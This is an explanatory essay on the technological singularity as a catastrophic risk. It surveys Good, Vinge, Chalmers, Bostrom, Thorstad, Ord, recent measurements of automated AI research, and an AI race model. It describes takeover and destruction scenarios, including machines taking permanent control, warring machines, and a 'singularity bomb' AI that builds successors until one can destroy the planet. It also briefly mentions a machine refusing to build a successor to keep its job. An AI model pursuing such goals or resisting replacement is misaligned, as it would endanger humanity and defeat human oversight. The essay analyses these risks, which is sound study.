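# The technological singularity as a catastrophic risk: arms races, planetary destruction and the argument from small probabilities

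## What is the singularity, and what dangers was it said to bring?

The technological singularity, or "intelligence explosion", is the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level. People who take it seriously tend to expect great benefits from it, and many also fear it. The idea was already half a century old when the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, listed several ways a singularity might end in catastrophe and argued that even a small chance of such an event calls for thought beforehand.

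### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The process that drives this intelligence explosion is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good did not think it mattered much whether each machine built a successor or rebuilt itself. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition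 by acquiring new equipment.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be a poor investment, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

He concluded from this that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but leaves out this condition. The condition matters because the reasoning before it concerns only how capable the machines would become, which does not determine whose purposes they would serve.

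Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) had put the danger more bluntly. He imagined a machine costing $100 million that was good enough to work on the design of a better one. People would then no longer need to work, and the result would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He expected little warning, since he doubted that a mechanical brain would be of much use until it was close to the critical size.

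By 1965 he sounded more hopeful. His paper of that year opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it gives better than even odds that someone would build one before the century ended. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value had been estimated at £100,000 million or more, but added that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

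### Vinge's word

The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a short piece for the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints the central passage. Vinge compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, and predicted that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He remarked that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, which would prevent the singularity and so keep the world intelligible.

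Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave a fuller account to a NASA symposium. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also credited an earlier use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, in a conversation reported by Stanislaw Ulam, spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

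Good describes a mechanism, while Vinge describes a limit on prediction, a point at which "our models must be discarded". Taken literally, that limit would rule out confident forecasts of disaster as well as of paradise. Vinge seems to have seen this, and he offered only analogies for what comes afterwards, chiefly the rise of humankind and the ways in which people treat animals. On that basis he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening one. He thought prevention hopeless because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

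### The senses of "singularity"

The word has since taken on several meanings, and Chalmers separates three. In the loose sense, a singularity is any period in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. Von Neumann's remark fits this sense. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word in roughly the same way in July 2026, when he said that the world was now in the singularity but described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point.

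In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, as a quantity does at a singularity in mathematics. Chalmers gives an example. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor can do the same. The first generation takes two years by the calendar, the next takes one, the next six months, and the sum

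2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

never exceeds four. Ten generations would be complete about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, with machines some 1,000 times as fast as the first and 2.6 times as intelligent. By the end of that year there would have been infinitely many generations. Physics forbids this, as Chalmers says, since energy is finite. He thinks the example still gives some reason to expect that speed and intelligence could go far beyond the human range before physical limits stopped them.

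The example combines two processes that can occur separately. If the machines never got faster and each generation still added 10% every two years, intelligence would take nearly fifteen years to double. If they got faster without getting more intelligent, the result would be very quick machines with the same abilities as before. Chalmers calls Good's intelligence explosion the core sense of "singularity", and it requires neither a gain in speed nor anything becoming infinite. In his 2012 reply to commentators on the paper, he defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. That is the sense that matters for the dangers discussed here.

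Chalmers uses three labels for the stages along the way. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, which he admits is a simplification. He also measures it by behaviour alone, because a system whose outputs were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He argues that AI++ will arrive within centuries unless something such as a war, or a decision not to build it, prevents it.

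### Chalmers's three dangers

Early in the paper, Chalmers lists the potential benefits of a singularity, including a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances. The potential dangers he lists are "an end to the human race", "an arms race of warring machines" and "the power to destroy the planet". He adds that "even a small chance" of a singularity makes it worth considering in advance how one might unfold and whether people could steer it towards a good result.

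The passage gives no argument for any of the three dangers, and they differ in kind. The first is an outcome. The second combines two situations that can occur separately. States or companies might race to build the most capable AI without fighting, and a footnote in Chalmers's paper, on a discussion with cadets at West Point, concerns this kind of race. Or machines might fight, either for their owners or for themselves. The third is a capability, which somebody might hold for centuries without using it, as several governments have so far held large nuclear arsenals.

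The fear that machines might fight each other is older than Chalmers's paper. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought there should sooner or later be only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. He was not very worried about the first two. He supposed that if America and Russia built one each, the machines would hold a summit by satellite and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which he called a possible route to world government.

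A second footnote in Chalmers's paper describes the worst case, which he names a "singularity bomb". This is an AI+ whose designers have given it two values in order of priority. The first is the destruction of the planet, or of a certain population. The second is the creation of ever more intelligent systems with the same values, until one of them achieves the first. In theory, the second value makes the design so dangerous because an AI+, which is only somewhat more intelligent than the cleverest human, might be unable to destroy a planet itself but could start a line of successors that eventually found a way. Chalmers attaches the footnote to a remark that financial, intellectual or military rivalry may lead developers to ignore constraints that would make AI safer. Carelessness alone would not produce a singularity bomb, however, because somebody has to want the planet or the population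 destroyed.

### What counts as destruction

Phrases like "the end of the world" can refer to at least four different outcomes, and evidence that one is possible may be irrelevant to whether another is.

A global catastrophe does enormous harm across the world but leaves survivors who can recover. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He calls a danger "endurable" if they can and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. A war that killed a billion people would be global and endurable if the survivors rebuilt.

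An existential catastrophe is global and terminal. In his later paper *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to destroy, drastically and for ever, what that life could have become. The second half of the definition could apply even if nobody died, for example if machines took permanent control of human affairs and left people no say in the future. Taken literally, the first half would not cover human extinction if the machines that replaced humanity flourished, because they would themselves be intelligent life that began on Earth. Most people would still count the end of humanity as an existential catastrophe, and the term usually means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

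Even so, the boundaries of the concept are unclear. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and asks, among other things, whether to judge by how events turn out or by the prospects at the time. Suppose that a war leaves ten thousand survivors who have a one in five chance of ever rebuilding. The catastrophe has already happened if we judge by their prospects, but nobody can say for several centuries if we judge by the outcome.

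The other two outcomes concern the Earth itself. The ruin of the biosphere is the loss of the conditions that support complex life on the planet's surface. The physical destruction of the planet means breaking up or scattering its rock and metal. This would also destroy the biosphere and, as long as nobody lives anywhere else, kill everyone. But a disease could kill every human being and leave the forests standing, and the biosphere could collapse while the planet stayed intact. Of Chalmers's three dangers, only the power to destroy the planet, read literally, involves physical destruction of the planet, the most extreme outcome.

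### The argument in four premises

Chalmers goes from the dangers to his advice in two sentences. Spelled out, and with the emphasis on war and destruction, the argument needs four premises:

1. There is a non-negligible chance of a singularity.
2. If it comes, there is a non-negligible chance that it brings war or destruction on a planetary scale.
3. What people do beforehand can change the odds.
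4. A small chance of so great a loss is reason enough to act.

The third premise, that people can affect the danger, is the easiest to overlook. People may dread a danger that nobody can affect, but they have no reason to act on it. Vinge accepted a version of this premise even though he thought the singularity was unavoidable. He wrote that people can still set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, although it may not be clear which push is the right one.

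The probabilities in the first two premises multiply. If, for illustration, the chance of a singularity were one in ten, and the chance of planetary destruction given a singularity were also one in ten, the combined chance would be one in a hundred. The third premise concerns how much of that risk anyone could remove, which might be nearly all of it or almost none. Moderate chances at each step can thus quickly produce a small overall chance, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise.

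How much support the argument needs also depends on what "act" means. Chalmers asks his readers to think, which takes few resources and can begin while the third premise is still in doubt, since whether anything can be done is one of the things to think about. Devoting money and working lives to the problem needs more support, because both have other uses. Anyone who proposes it has to show that the work would probably shift the odds by enough to justify giving up those uses. Restricting AI development, by law or by force, needs the strongest support, because it binds people who never agreed to it and delays the cures and wealth that Chalmers lists alongside the dangers. It could also make matters worse, if Vinge was right that a ban only gives the lead to whoever ignores it.

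## How likely is an intelligence explosion?

Chalmers's warning requires only a small chance of a singularity, but he argued that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Most of the later dispute is about one step in that argument.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers starts from three premises. The equivalence premise holds that there will be human-level AI within centuries. The extension premise holds that AI will lead to AI+ within decades. The amplification premise holds that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. All three include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or unwillingness.

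He supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Machine learning, one of the routes he listed, has advanced so quickly since then that the harder questions now concern the other two premises.

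The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if engineers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. A learning algorithm is more promising, since its designers can improve it or train it for longer.

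Chalmers defends the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a chain in which each machine creates a successor that exceeds it by a similar margin, up to AI++. The chain holds only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. The outcome depends heavily on whether the increases are proportionate. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold, which is the multiple Chalmers uses as an example of what AI++ might require. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

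Chalmers counts such diminishing returns among the structural obstacles to a singularity. Two others are that human intelligence might be near the maximum possible, and that humans might fall just short of being able to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds both unlikely, partly because it would be surprising if evolution had just reached an upper limit.

Correlation obstacles arise if growth in a self-improving ability does not improve other abilities. Programming skill might increase explosively while skill at science, diplomacy or war hardly improved. A runaway gain in programming would threaten the planet only to the extent that it also increased dangerous abilities. Chalmers replies that a superb designer need not have those abilities itself, as long as it can design systems that do.

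Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, are things that could prevent an intelligence explosion even if it were possible. Some are circumstances, such as a disaster or an energy shortage. Others are motives, since people might forbid building more intelligent machines, or the machines themselves might decline to build them. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely reason that a singularity would never happen.

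### Bostrom's growth equation

Whether the gains shrink is a question about rates, which Chalmers treated informally. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put it as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation is close to a definition, so any forecast made with it depends on what one assumes about these two quantities.

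Bostrom's example starts with a system that doubles in intelligence every 18 months while people apply a constant effort. Each doubling is a bigger step than the one before, so if constant effort produces them all, recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I, where I is the level of intelligence. Now let the system join in the work and contribute effort in proportion to its intelligence. If we choose units so that it starts at I = 1 and at that point contributes as much as all the people together, total effort is 1 + I, and

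dI/dt = k(1 + I)I, with k = ln 2/18 per month.

The solution, with t in months, is

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18).

The left side stays below 1 for any finite intelligence, and the right side reaches 1 at 18 months, so intelligence goes to infinity at that point. It first doubles after about 7.5 months and passes a thousand times its starting level less than a day before the 18 months are up.

The model produces an explosion only if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential, as Bostrom notes, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear. The model therefore shows what an explosion would require, but it is not evidence that one will happen. Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, combined with progress in software.

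### Thorstad's five doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. Thorstad argues that much faster growth, sustained until machines exceed humans as humans exceed mice, is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

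He then gives three reasons to expect growth to slow. First, good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. For every billion dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Each doubling under Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Second, bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Third, physical limits rule out some improvements. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a circuit can take only so much energy before it overheats.

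Thorstad's fifth doubt is whether rapid growth in quantities such as computing power produces similar growth in intelligence. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He invites critics of his choice of metrics to supply others that show exponential increases, but writes that "so far, no plausible metrics have been provided."

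Chalmers defends proportionality with a single example. He suggests that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet this small difference was enough for Turing to design a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the early days of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. He adds that the example concerns design skill rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines.

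Thorstad argues that Bostrom's appeal to Moore's law fails for two reasons. The effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and intelligence does not grow in step with hardware. Bostrom also mentions larger training sets, more hardware and quick improvements to the first emulated brain. Thorstad finds these believable but too small to produce an intelligence explosion. He thinks the suggestion that one clever software insight might be enough only restates the hope for an explosion.

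His cautionary example is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to two thousand years of population data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives that date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. Population did rise steeply for a while, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed, which the curve had not predicted despite fitting the earlier data well, and the United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

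The example is a good reason to distrust anyone who follows a growth curve to its vertical asymptote. It has less force against Chalmers, who expects growth to be very steep for a time and then stop. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. Both sides think growth would slow eventually, but they disagree about how far it would get first, which philosophical argument cannot settle without measurements.

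### A research workforce that builds itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to address the question using measurements. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, rival companies with a commercial stake in the answer. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This is a weaker requirement than Chalmers's, because progress could speed up that much and still stop well short of AI++.

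The focus is on software, because a better AI system can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. As AI systems get better at AI research, they enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better systems. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on research work that would take a person up to a day, so the same computers could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do.

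Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, r. Chan and colleagues take the underlying equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, better software increases research effort proportionally, so the right-hand side becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Relative growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

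More simply, r is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. When AI does all the research, each doubling of quality also doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, it takes the same time, and if r is below 1, it takes longer.

This helps answer Thorstad's point that ideas are getting harder to find. By his figures, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of input, so r was about 5 even though ideas were getting harder to find. Falling research productivity is thus compatible with an explosion. Chip research is still an imperfect precedent, because its inputs included a lot of expensive equipment, which AI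 researchers could not produce just by thinking. For software alone, only the effect of extra labour counts, which makes r lower.

For AI software, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

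Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, then nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. From this, Chan and colleagues project a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation. AI would then advance as far in five weeks or so as it now does in a year.

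The projection holds only if r stays where it is and nothing else slows progress. Toward the bottom of the first interval, at an r of 0.73 with the same β, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last. The historical estimates may also be too high. They come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements only help on large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a training run uses a lot of computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, r would be lower than these estimates. But the estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat greater capability as equivalent to more researchers, when a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

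### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already part of r. The other frictions are not, and the evidence on them is thin.

Limited data suggest that computing power may be the most serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the most advanced models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and they may get better at it.

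Training data might also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that know more than they do. Developers have worked around these limits in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI system can make a change, run a test and observe the result, but it suits biology much less because feedback comes slowly from real organisms. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin in AI research and be slow to reach other fields, which would be a correlation obstacle of the kind Chalmers described.

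Some tasks may resist automation, which is the bottleneck Thorstad raised. In a 2026 economic model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. This partly answers the objection, but the result is theoretical, and no data show which research tasks will resist automation or how much they matter.

The last friction, which seems the hardest for a larger workforce to remove, is that some work takes time. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the projection of a tenfold speed-up, the third doubling takes less than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The projection can come true only if most of the gains arrive without a new training run, or if runs become much shorter. Chan and colleagues note that developers can improve an existing model repeatedly and can also make training more efficient,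 but they admit that it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### When growth really reaches infinity

If the doubling times in that projection kept shrinking for ever, all the doublings would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite at the end. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the infinite result also depends on a simplification.

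Equations like Bostrom's treat self-improvement as continuous, whereas in practice it comes in rounds. One AI system has to finish building or improving the next before the next can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the generation times, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the gains in capability. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

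- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Chalmers's example of machines that take two years, then one, then six months meets both conditions. The speed at which the rounds shorten matters most. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit. Only finitely many rounds then fit before any given date, so there is no singularity, however large each gain is. If the rounds instead last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 are enough for a singularity.

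Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because making an improvement and putting it to use takes some minimum amount of time. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for their own models, in which any fixed delay in using improvements prevents growth from reaching infinity, even when r is above 1. Ord finds it plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI takes over the research and the rounds shorten, then continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off at a ceiling that might be well below the limits of intelligence itself.

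As Ord himself says, none of this makes an intelligence explosion safe. Even if automation only made research ten times as fast and left the curve otherwise unchanged, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

Ord also argues that measuring r can't settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the returns over the whole course of improvement. Returns above 1 over a short stretch are evidence for an explosion but not proof, and returns below 1 are likewise only evidence against one.

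### What METR's time horizons measure

Thorstad asked for a plausible metric that shows exponential gains, and one now exists. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 METR had found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer. It found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according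 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months, or eightfold growth a year. A separate index, described in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Thorstad's statement about metrics is no longer true as he wrote it, and part of his older evidence now looks weaker. Ord points out that chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so whether progress in chess counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale used.

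That argument also applies to the time horizon, which is just one scale among many. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. It would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection, though such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it goes. Exponential growth in time horizons doesn't necessarily mean exponential growth in intelligence, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence on which to check.

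The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training by trial and reward works best. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so weakness at this task might hold up the rest of the process in which AI systems build better ones.

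Most importantly, r cannot be calculated from the trend alone, because the trend measures only the output of AI research, and r also depends on the input. Suppose that software quality doubled six times over some period. If research effort doubled three times over the same period, r was 2. If effort doubled twelve times, r was one half, but the graph of progress would look the same. Some of the rise in time horizons also comes from bigger computers rather than better software. A steep curve shows that AI companies have been getting results from rapidly growing inputs, but not that AI could keep up the pace on a fixed stock of computers.

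### Has self-improvement always stalled?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion based on the evidence up to November 2025. He wrote that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Every experiment designed to produce it had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people had made all the major advances in design. He also wrote that research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. This last comparison is weak because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

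Much has changed since he wrote. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic also reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing published research results, and had saturated the test fifteen months later. One automated system produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

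The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues, who build forecasting models of AI progress, now all expect that 2027 will bring AI systems that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers.

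A lot depends on this one estimate. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The company's view was also quite different a few months earlier. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quoted Anthropic as estimating that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the boost to productivity that it was then seeing. Redwood, an AI safety research group, thought this far too high and guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. Since people that close to the data disagree so widely about how much a faster workforce speeds up progress, outsiders should not rely heavily on a factor of two.

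Even if the figure is right, it is ambiguous. We would expect progress at twice the old rate in the early stages of an explosion, but also if AI gave research a single large boost and r turned out to be below 1, in which case the gains would fade.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, defends a more careful version of El Louadi's position. He accepts that parts of the loop exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a programming system that rewrites its own code, and some of its changes make it better at making further changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some used to train the model it runs on. But he denies that anyone has made the parts sustain one another without human direction. He compares the problem to making a living cell from simple chemicals, where seventy years of work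 have produced many of the components but nothing alive. He also doubts that a system trained toward goals people set could invent a new framework of ideas, as the creators of calculus and quantum mechanics did.

Klainerman is right that nobody has demonstrated a self-sustaining loop, and Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger one. They also list failures that still require human help, including research debugging problems that experienced people can solve but OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot. Later developments count against El Louadi's stronger claim that self-improvement always stalls. The claim was always a poor guide to the future, because the loop can become self-sustaining only when AI does nearly all of the work, and until 2026 it did very little.

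Chalmers's first premise requires only a non-negligible chance. A critic who rejects it would have to be confident that r is below 1 or that some friction would stop the loop almost immediately. That confidence would be hard to justify, because the central estimates of r are all above 1 and the evidence on the frictions is mixed. However, the chance that deserves to be taken seriously is mainly that of a sharp, temporary acceleration. The case for reaching AI++ still depends on the proportionality thesis holding far beyond anything anyone has measured.

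## Would the prospect of a singularity set off a race between states or companies?

While working on his 2010 paper, Chalmers discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the armed forces or another branch of government might try to prevent AI or AI+, given the risks of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers reports a consensus that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. On this reasoning, AI+ would be risky for the United States, but far riskier if China built it. He added that one might expect an AI arms race once governments understood what an intelligence explosion could do.

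The cadets' reasoning assumes that somebody else will build AI+ if the United States does not, and that it matters a great deal whose AI+ it is. If nobody could control such a system, an American one would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one, and hurrying would be pointless. If its owner could control it, an intelligence explosion might turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for a single actor to dominate all others.

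A winner-take-all prize encourages carelessness. A month of extra testing might lose a developer the whole prize, whereas in most markets a company that finishes second can still sell its product and loses only a month of sales. The developer also bears only part of the harm if the untested system goes wrong, since a disaster would hurt everyone.

### The race as a model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this incentive into a mathematical model, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first AI, under the following rules:

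- Each team has a capability c. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
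- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The number µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the difference in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and if µ is 10, it gains a tenth of that.

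In one example, two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and 90% of those wins succeed, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to lower its safety, so they won't both keep taking full precautions.

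The cutting stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n if there are n teams. The two balance when

s × e/µ = 1/n, that is, when s = µ/(en).

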